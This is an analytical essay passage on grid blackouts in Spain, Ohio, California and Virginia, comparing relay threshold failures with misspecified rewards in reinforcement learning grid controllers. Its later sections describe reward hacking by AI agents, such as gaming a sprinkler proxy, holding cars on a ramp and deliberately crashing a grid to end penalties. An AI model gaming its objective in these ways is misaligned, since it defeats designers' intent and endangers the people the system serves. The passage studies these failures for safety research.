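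Spanish rules added a second effect by having wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American research institute EPRI, gives a power factor range of 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt, so a 355 MW trip removes up to 72 Mvar of absorption.

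In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage across the peninsula twice began to oscillate. To damp the oscillations, the operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but each measure also tended to raise the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, voltages had settled below 420 kV by 12:32.

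| Time | Event | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | About 500 |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units trip or reduce output | 208 |
| Same period | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar trips | About 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects several plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 |
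| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, opens | |

Automatic load shedding started at 12:33:19 and worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

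Relays contained the collapse by opening the lines to France when the grids on either side fell out of step. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, much as the Homer City trips had helped to protect Pennsylvania in 2003. EPRI found that the transmission grid's protection played no substantial part in the cascade, whereas line relays had done much to spread the 2003 blackout in Ohio. NERC's load limits can't explain the improvement, because they don't apply in Spain and the Spanish lines were lightly loaded.

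### A limit with no room above it

In most of Europe, the voltage on a 400 kV grid may rise to 420 kV, but Spain allowed 435 kV. Spanish power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which a plant was allowed to trip was therefore 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, lists this low margin among the causes.

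EPRI found that the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At that rate, a 5 kV margin lasts ten seconds. With a limit of 420 kV, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV and would have lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Automatic equipment could act within ten seconds, but operators who had to choose a reactor and connect it by hand could not. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. France has automated about half of its reactors, according to Bialek.

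Sources disagree about how often the Spanish grid could run at 435 kV. The panel's briefing, citing the Spanish regulator CNMC, states that such voltages may occur "on occasion". EPRI writes that CNMC interpreted the rules as allowing continuous operation at that level. If EPRI is right, some plants could legally trip at a voltage at which the grid was allowed to operate continuously.

This is a simple case of a misspecified objective, because an owner could follow the rules exactly and still have a plant that would join the cascade. Comparing two numbers in the rules was enough to find the conflict without a simulation, although the people who wrote the voltage limits and the people who set the plants' relays had different equipment in mind.

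### Which trips followed the rules

Many Spanish settings were stricter than the rules allowed. The panel found overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and some plants tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Other settings may have complied but responded to voltage in the wrong place. Enlit reports that the panel found some thresholds were applied to voltage measured away from the plant's grid connection point.

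| Trips | What is known | Did they follow the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that tripped after 12:33:18 | Voltage rose sharply and set off overvoltage protection | Probably, where the voltage had passed 435 or 440 kV |
| Rooftop solar | Two inverter makers' data link the trips to rising grid voltage | Probably; the panel wants a new requirement to ride through high voltage |
| Plants with low thresholds or no delay | The panel found many such settings | No, or not in line with what the grid needed |
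| The Granada and Badajoz trips, 1,082 MW | Overvoltage protection operated | Unclear, because voltages differed on the two sides of the transformers |
| Most of the 928 MW and the smaller units' 208 MW | No established cause | Unknown |

The Granada trip shows why the sorting is difficult. Several plants shared a transformer that linked their 220 kV network to the 400 kV grid. Modern Power Systems reports that the overvoltage relay was on the 220 kV side. Such transformers have tap changers, which adjust the ratio between the two voltages in steps and after a delay. EPRI thinks it most likely that the voltage on the 400 kV side rose too fast for the tap changer to compensate, so the 220 kV side went too high while the grid was still within its limit. In that case, the relay measured a real overvoltage at its location and operated as set, but the trip removed 355 MW from a grid whose voltage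 was acceptable.

Bialek writes that Spanish transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, which would make every earlier trip premature judged by transmission voltage. However, the final report's section on incident classification, as the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces it, records 16 seconds with voltage above 1.1 times normal, which is 440 kV on the 400 kV grid. Since the grid had collapsed by about 12:33:24, some of those seconds probably came before 12:33:18. Both statements can be true if the high readings came from the 220 kV network or from other substations, but the apparent conflict is a reason for caution about calling any single trip improper.

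Missing records make it harder to judge whether rewriting the settings has worked. In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, about 2,200 MW of generation had disconnected or dropped away by 12:33:18, not counting the large plants' reductions. The panel could not establish a cause for up to half of that. According to the final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the owners concerned all cited a lack of fault recordings. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had the same problem, and it does not seem to have improved much since.

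### The grid operator and the power companies

Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish transmission grid. In June 2025, it attributed the blackout to accumulated circumstances far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element (Red Eléctrica, 2025). A year after the blackout, its *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) maintained that the official reports show that the company did not fail and that no breach of its own led to the collapse.

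The N-1 argument correctly describes the whole sequence. But the first large piece of equipment to trip disconnected only 355 MW, about 1.4 percent of the 25,638 MW of Spanish load that Digital Substation says was lost in the blackout. A grid should easily absorb a loss of that size. This one did not, which suggests that it was already insecure before any large equipment tripped, and keeping it secure is mainly the operator's job.

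EPRI's review contains the fullest version of the power companies' case. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and EPRI completed it before the panel's final report. EPRI says that it assigns no blame, but its observations favour the companies, since it treats overvoltage trips during steady operation as "symptoms of a systemic voltage control issue". It also notes that the operator had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling generators that day than on any other day recorded in 2025, and that control-room staff carried out more than 100 manual switching actions during the morning. A speaker told a Congreso de los Diputados committee that several companies, including Iberdrola, had warned the operator beforehand about oscillations and abnormal voltages.

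That case explains why the voltage was high, but not why plants had thresholds below the required level. The panel also found that several of the companies' large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and Spanish rules set no economic penalty for missing them. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's own inquiry listed "apparently improper" disconnections of plants as one of three main elements, alongside insufficient voltage control and the oscillations.

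In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and 19 more cases over plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola, Repsol and the Basque energy agency, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). It opened others a week later. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reports that the cases can take up to 18 months and that CNMC does not regard them as assigning the cause of the blackout. Bialek, writing in August, knew of no results.

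A month before the first proceedings, CNMC (2026) had stated that, at the time of the blackout, the system already had the regulatory tools it needed. This fits the low thresholds, which broke existing rules, but it fits the 435 kV limit much less well because the problem there was the rules themselves.

Better thresholds alone might not have prevented the blackout. The voltage was rising before the Granada transformer tripped, and plants that had waited until 440 kV might have stayed connected only seconds longer. Those seconds would have helped only if other equipment had used them to lower the voltage, just as the overloaded lines in Ohio needed load shedding as well as relays that were slower to trip. The panel's simulations more strongly support another remedy, larger reserves of reactive power, which could have prevented the cascade. Spain has since begun to let renewable plants control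 voltage, which increases the amount of equipment available to do so.

### Solar plants that stopped during distant faults

Inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels to the grid, have their own protection built into their software. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Relays cleared the short circuits normally without cutting off any solar plant, but about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped anyway.

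A frequency calculation error caused roughly 700 MW of the loss. A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage waveform, and the inverters computed a frequency below 57 Hz from the distorted wave. They tripped at once, although the true frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that paused because the voltage had dipped below a threshold.

The fix for the calculation error was to make the inverters wait before tripping on frequency. When the Canyon 2 fire caused similar faults in October 2017, the error did not recur. But about 900 MW of solar generation still dropped out, partly because some inverters tripped on voltage spikes shorter than one cycle.

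Europe had its own warning on July 24, 2021, when a wildfire in France cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of the European grid for about half an hour. An estimated 3.8 gigawatts of small and medium-sized generation in the two countries disconnected itself, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July*. That is more than all the generation lost on April 28, 2025, before the final collapse began. New Power reports that Britain already had a long-running programme to get owners to change the settings that cause such disconnections.

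NERC has changed its rules as the equipment has changed. A draft of *PRC-024-4* (2024), its standard on generators' trip settings, limited the standard to synchronous machines, which are mostly conventional generators. The American Public Power Association describes new requirements for inverters' performance and ride-through. A performance rule looks better suited to the problem than a rule about settings, because the inverters at Blue Cut had a reasonable frequency threshold but calculated the frequency badly.

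### Data centres that left together

Power Magazine reports that a 230 kV line in Virginia developed a permanent fault on July 10, 2024, after one of its lightning arresters failed. Automatic equipment tried to reclose the line, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The relays cleared every fault normally, but about 1,500 MW of data-centre load still disconnected from the grid.

Data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through an interruption. Their controls commonly follow what NERC (2025) calls a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy, in which the data centre moves to its own supply after several voltage dips in a short time and stays there. Many sites then had to switch back to the grid by hand, and Data Center Dynamics reports that the load stayed off the grid for hours.

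This is sensible for the data centre, because repeated dips can signal worse to come and an interruption can be expensive. But dozens of sites applied the same rule to the same dips. NERC's review, as summarised by NS Energy, found that the grid's operators had not anticipated such a loss. Planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale. When load disappears, frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power, and this same effect drove the Spanish cascade. In Virginia the voltage never became dangerous, though operators had to bring it down.

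It happened again on February 17, 2025, with about 1,500 MW. On July 22, 2026, at 07:56, a fault on another 230 kV line moved about 3,800 MW to back-up power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes this as the largest load transfer experienced by PJM, the region's grid operator, and gives voltage ride-through as the likely reason. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. The chair of its operating committee said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

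New rules have come slowly. In March 2025 NERC was still asking whether its standards should cover large loads at all. In January 2026 it published a review of cryptocurrency-mining sites that also cut their load during normally cleared faults (NERC, 2026). It then prepared a Level 3 alert on large computing loads, with publication planned for around May 4 (NERC, 2026). The alert sets out "Essential Actions" for the companies under NERC's rules, including some on protection and control. The 3,800 MW event came about eleven weeks later, too soon to count as a failure of the alert, but it also came two years after the first event, which is a long time to leave a known problem in place while the load grows.

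### Old mistakes in new equipment

In these cases, many devices share a threshold or rule, each measures conditions only at its own location, and one disturbance triggers them all. After each event, engineers correct the kind of device that failed, but the next event involves a kind that the correction did not cover, such as transformers in 2011, inverters in 2016 and data centres in 2024.

This is better evidence than the misoperation rates for the view that settings encode the wrong objective. The inverters' frequency error did not return after it was corrected. But Spain also shows that a good specification is not enough if nobody checks whether equipment meets it. Leveson's account seems stronger here because it covers who was supposed to enforce each limit and what information they had. The panel similarly urged regulators to monitor whether grid rules work and to use penalties and incentives,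 though its own recommendations are voluntary.

The interactions in Spain give Perrow's argument some support. Measures against oscillations raised the voltage, and load shedding, a safeguard, raised it further. Few people would have predicted that whole sequence, but its parts were less surprising. EPRI describes overvoltage trips in Spain in earlier years, and the panel noted that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. In Virginia, the same mechanism appeared three times in just over two years, which counts against Perrow's argument.

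Perrow might answer that as long as the grid keeps adding new kinds of equipment, it will keep adding new thresholds, and the rules for them will always come too late. That may well be true, but the main difficulty would then be the speed of change. Introducing new equipment more slowly or with better supervision would reduce the risk, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow's.

The best evidence will probably come from the smaller events, since the next blackout on the scale of 2003 or 2025 may be decades away. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before a crisis. Faults on 230 kV lines are also common enough that it should be clear within a few years whether Virginia's data centres can now ride through them.

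## Do learned controllers fail in the same way?

The relays, inverters and data-centre controls in these blackouts all followed rules that people wrote, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a common method for control problems, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which picks an action for each situation, to increase the total reward. The designers write the reward and usually the simulation, but not the policy.

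A policy can therefore score well without doing what its designers want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) categorizes the ways this can happen, including harmful side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift, and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Another problem appears only when several controllers share one system.

### Side effects that the reward leaves out

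A cleaning robot whose reward counts only dirt has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that a complex environment contains too many such "vases" for designers to write a penalty for each. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds, include a standard test in which the agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings.

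The problem persists in current systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language model agents in the same gridworlds. Training directly on the reward reliably raised the visible score, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

Zone 3 fits this description well. Its rule does not account for the power that a trip pushes onto other lines, which was the most harmful effect of the Sammis-Star trip. Unlike the omission in the vase example, this one was not an oversight, because engineers knew where the power would go and relied on the rest of the grid to carry it.

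### Gaming a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. When an agent scores well on the proxy in a way they did not intend, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a gridworld in which an agent should water tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, so the proxy rewards the agent for standing there even though the plants stay dry.

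In a more realistic case from the same paper, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true goal is a short average commute. Suppose 20 cars merge smoothly and all drive at 12 metres per second. If the agent instead holds two cars on the ramp indefinitely and the other 18 speed up to 15, the average speed rises to 13.5, but the average commute gets worse because two drivers never get home.

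*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from simulations with loopholes, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The sprinkler case could count as either.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies for the true reward and measured how much true reward they earned. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as the models grew larger, and the true reward fell. The paper sorts the flaws into three kinds, and zone 3 has a counterpart for each.

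| Flaw in the proxy | Traffic example | Zone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Smooth driving, which lowers emissions, counts for too little against commute time | A needless trip counts for too little against a missed fault |
| Wrong concept | Speed stands in for commute time | Low impedance stands in for a short circuit |
| Too narrow a scope | Only part of the road counts | Only the relay's own line counts |

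A relay, however, never tries a different reach to see whether it scores better. An engineer had set the Sammis-Star relay's reach, and the error in that setting was the same on August 14 as on any normal day before. Training moves a policy toward whatever behavior the reward overvalues, so a reward that is right in most situations can still produce a policy that steers toward the few where it is wrong.

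The people who choose settings do search, though. A plant owner looking for the cheapest setting that a grid code allows is doing something close to gaming. Programs can search too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids* (Wu, Kalathil and colleagues, 2020) cites work that uses reinforcement learning to choose the settings of ordinary overcurrent relays. The finished relay would contain a plain threshold, but the program could have chosen that threshold by exploiting a flaw in the simulation.

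### Conditions outside the training range

Grid control has a documented example of distribution shift. In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe a 2020 track in which teams trained agents on grids with 10 to 30 percent renewable energy. The final test used shares of 17, 22, 27 and 32 percent. At least one agent finished each scenario at the two lower shares, but no agent finished seven of the scenarios at 27 and 32 percent.

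This is only partly a case of distribution shift, because 27 percent was inside the training range. More renewable energy also made the grid harder to run.

The relays of 2003 are a clearer case, because their reach suited normal voltage and moderate load, and that afternoon the grid had neither. But anyone with the settings sheet could have worked out what a zone 3 relay would do at 80 percent voltage, even if no one had planned for it. A trained policy also acts in unfamiliar conditions, but testing it is usually the only practical way to find out what it will do. The results can be very different from those in familiar conditions, as when researchers moved the fault detectors to other relays and false alarms nearly quadrupled.

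### Relays trained alone and together

The 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, one of the few attempts to train the relays themselves, shows how controllers can do well separately and worse as a group. The researchers used a standard model of a distribution feeder, a line that branches out from one substation to 34 nodes, with solar panels supplying up to 30 percent of the load. Each relay is a neural network that receives its own recent current measurements. When it detects a fault, it starts a countdown, and the breaker opens at zero unless the relay cancels the countdown because another device has cleared the fault.

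The 2020 paper describes its rewards only as large or small. *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives numerical rewards for an earlier version of the method, tested on part of the same feeder.

| Situation | Trip | Stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | −150 | +3 |
| Fault in the relay's own section | +120 | −3 per time step |
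| Fault that the next relay failed to clear | +100 | −2 per time step |
| Fault elsewhere | −150 | +5 |

These numbers imply a cost threshold like the one for an ordinary relay. If p is the probability of a fault in the relay's own section, and otherwise there is no fault, tripping beats staying closed for one more step when

120p − 150(1 − p) > −3p + 3(1 − p)

This gives p > 0.55, far above the 0.02 that represented the traditional preference for dependability. The comparison is loose because a relay that stays closed can measure again a few milliseconds later, so waiting does little harm.

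The group's reward is the sum of the relays' individual rewards. It is a local proxy because it omits customers cut off and lines overloaded elsewhere. This does little harm on a branching feeder, because there is no parallel line to overload and a trip by the nearest relay disconnects the fewest customers. The reward would be much less suitable for the 345 kV lines in Ohio, where a trip that was harmless in itself could overload the next line.

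The 2020 study ran each test on 5,000 random simulated episodes.

| Errors in 5,000 episodes | Trained relays | Overcurrent relays |
|---|---|---|
| One relay: missed faults | 16 | 773 |
| One relay: needless trips with no fault | 0 | 0 |
| Two relays: missed faults | 19 | 696 |
| Two relays: coordination failures | 64 | 315 |

The single trained relay failed in 0.32 percent of the faults. If two such relays failed independently, about 32 episodes would go wrong. The pair failed in 83, assuming no episode appears in both rows, and most of these were coordination failures. The pair's failure rate is still low, and it fell to 0.62 percent in a separate test with peak load raised by 10 percent, perhaps because that test used only hours near the peak. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

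The overcurrent relays did so badly largely because of distribution shift. The researchers had set them for the feeder without solar panels or changing load, and under those conditions the pair missed only 21 faults and miscoordinated 13 times. Solar panels supply part of the fault current locally, so the substation relay measures less of it.

The 2019 paper offers a fairer comparison because it recalculated the overcurrent relay's threshold for the test conditions. That relay still failed in 7.7 percent of faults in its own section, compared with 0.26 percent for the trained relay. Load current and fault current overlapped, so no single threshold could separate them. The trained relay's performance began to get noticeably worse once peak load was more than 15 percent above the level it had trained on.

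The problem of joint behaviour applies to the ordinary relays of 2003 at least as well as to learned controllers. Generator relays and load shedding each followed a defensible rule, but they acted in the wrong order.

Learned relays still need to be coordinated. If several learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn, and training may never converge. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training the relay furthest from the substation first, freezing its policy, and then training the next one back. This works because each relay on a feeder depends only on the relays further out. On a transmission grid, where the relays at A and B can each back up lines beyond the other, there is no furthest relay to start from.

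### How the competitions score an agent

Agents in Learning to Run a Power Network do the job of grid operators, and the relays are part of their environment. An agent can switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations and, in later editions, change the output of generators. Each step represents five minutes. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives the goal as cost-effective control that keeps people and equipment safe.

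The scoring has moved closer to that goal over time. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the first competition scored agents on the total spare capacity across all lines, with a score of zero if the grid failed. The 2020 competition used the cost of running the grid for a week, rescaled so that an immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0 and finishing the week scored 80. An agent could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs further, but none did. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59 on one track and 51 on the other.

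This score does include a system-level cost, but a run ends as soon as any customers lose supply, and the agents have no action for shedding load. Cutting off one small town to save the rest would therefore count as losing. No agent could learn from this competition to shed load in time, as FirstEnergy's operators needed to do in 2003.

The simulator, Grid2Op, disconnects overloaded lines by fixed rules. By default, a line opens after two steps above its thermal limit. According to Grid2Op's documentation, it opens immediately at a higher limit, for instance twice the thermal limit. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) gives 15 minutes as an example of how long an overload may last.

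The simulator's overload protection waits far longer than the relays in Ohio did. Sammis-Star, overloaded by about 20 percent, would have had about ten minutes before tripping in the simulator instead of two seconds. The simulator also manages voltage for the agent, so no relay trips on low voltage. The loss of Sammis-Star and the separation of the Northeast were 4 minutes and 48 seconds apart, less than one simulator step, so an agent that had learned to fix overloads at its next turn would have been too late for the entire cascade.

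Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a set of test tasks, on the same simulator. They say that the disconnection rule does not fully match real practice, and their reason is that operators try to prevent overheating at all costs, not that real relays may be faster.

### What the agents train on

Competitors can choose their own training reward, which doesn't have to resemble the final score. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) collects the rewards of published agents. Most of these rewards measure how heavily lines are loaded and add a penalty for losing the grid.

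| Controller | What earns reward | System-level cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's 2020 winner | Time survived | In part: supply counts, money does not |
| Many other competition agents | Spare line capacity, often with a penalty for a blackout | No, a proxy that covers the whole grid |
| *RL2Grid* agents | Survival, few overloads, low cost | Yes, with weights that the designers choose |
| Relays in the studies by Wu and colleagues | Each relay's own correct decisions | No, a local proxy |

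A proxy that covers the whole grid can still be wrong. In one common version, each line with current F and limit L earns

1 − (F / L)²

and an overloaded line earns nothing. A disconnected line carries no current, so by this formula it earns the full 1. Take two parallel lines with limits of 1,000 and 300 amperes that carry 270 amperes each. They earn 0.93 and 0.19, or 1.12 together. If the agent opens the smaller line, the other carries 540 amperes and earns 0.71, and the total rises to 1.71. The connection now depends on a single line, yet the reward has gone up by half.

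Designers have worked around this problem. Most agents since 2020 leave reconnection to a fixed rule, which would quickly reconnect the line. The winner of the 2022 competition trained on a reward that falls with every line out of service, and Marchesini and colleagues penalize each disconnected line by a fixed amount.

Such flaws may matter less than one would expect. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with six different rewards and found that the choice of reward had little effect on how long the agents survived. With no opponent disconnecting lines, the agents survived for 84 to 89 percent of the time steps, and one given a constant reward for surviving did as well as the rest.

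However, their own figures vary more for agents that had trained against such an opponent. When these agents ran the grid without one, they survived 45 to 74 percent of the steps. Adding a large bonus for finishing and a large penalty for failing gave the best result in the first group and the worst in the second. This suggests that how well a reward works depends on the training conditions, although some of the spread may be due to chance.

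Writing the safety rule into the task has not solved the problem either. Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with explicit limits on overloads, and they broke those limits more severely than agents trained without them. The researchers suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn. A relay, by contrast, compares every measurement with its limit and cannot trade that limit off against other goals.

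### Little research on bad rewards for grids

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to focus on reward misspecification in grid control. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) comes closest. It warns in a short passage that if most steps carry a negative reward, an agent may learn to crash the grid early because a crash stops the negative rewards.

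Whether that happens depends on the penalties and on how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose the agent loses 1 point at every step and 300 points for a blackout, which ends the run. Over a week of 2,016 steps, an agent that counts all steps equally loses fewer points by causing a blackout at once. Many agents, however, give later steps less weight. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the agent can lose at most 100 points by keeping the lights on, so it does better to avoid the blackout. A designer who changes the discount for unrelated reasons could therefore turn a safe reward into a dangerous one.

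Designers do catch some errors early. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes a simulator for the competitions, rejects a penalty on the number of overloaded lines because a line at 99 percent of its limit would count the same as an empty one, and small fluctuations around 100 percent would make the penalty jump. It uses the squared loading of each line instead, and adds separate penalties for cutting off customers and for switching. But these remarks are incidental to other work. No one appears to have looked systematically for policies that exploit a set of grid rewards, as Pan and colleagues did for traffic and other tasks.

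### Reading a setting, testing a policy

Anyone who can read a settings sheet can check a conventional relay. The reach at Argenta was a single number, first 88 ohms and later 55. The trained relay in the 2020 study by Wu and colleagues has 32,768 weights just between its 256-unit and 128-unit layers, and no single weight corresponds to a reach or a delay. An engineer can test the trained relay on thousands of simulated faults, but the results cover only the simulated conditions.

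Readable settings help only if people check them. The settings in Ohio and the conflict between Spain's voltage limit and its plants' trip thresholds were readable for years. A utility that had to test a trained relay because it could not read it might conceivably learn more about that relay than about one whose settings it could read but never checked.

A correction to a setting also stays in place, as it did with the frequency error in California's inverters. A trained policy can be just as fixed once its weights are in a device, as Wu and colleagues intend, but retraining it to remove one error may change its behaviour in situations it had handled well. In their scheme, retraining the first relay would also change the conditions for the second, which learned to work with a frozen version of the first.

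If a manufacturer installed the same trained policy in every substation, the policy's errors would be a common mode of failure, as the shared method of choosing relay reach was in 2003. The policy's errors would be harder to find in advance.

### For and against the comparison

The best reason to use the relays as an example is that so much is known about them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* names the shortage of controlled settings in which researchers can reliably reproduce reward hacking as a major obstacle. The 2003 blackout was not a controlled experiment, but the public record includes the times of the trips, some of the settings and a simulation that matches the recordings. Outsiders can therefore check each step of a large failure in which the line relays followed their specifications. Relays are also simple enough to rule out a hidden internal process as the explanation.

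The main objection is that the comparison stretches the word "objective" to cover any threshold. A household fuse that blows at an inconvenient time would then have a misspecified objective too, and the phrase would mean little more than that a device did something unwanted. The comparison could also mislead. Someone who learned about specification problems from relays might expect to fix them by correcting one bad number, but a learned controller may exploit another gap in its objective after the next round of training.

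The objection is weaker if we compare the designers. The engineer who chose the reach at Sammis and the researcher who writes a reward for line loading both had to replace a broad purpose with something measurable, so their mistakes can be similar. But relays and learned controllers behave differently after the designer has made that choice. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues saw in larger models came from a more capable search, and we can't use the history of relays to estimate how often to expect them.
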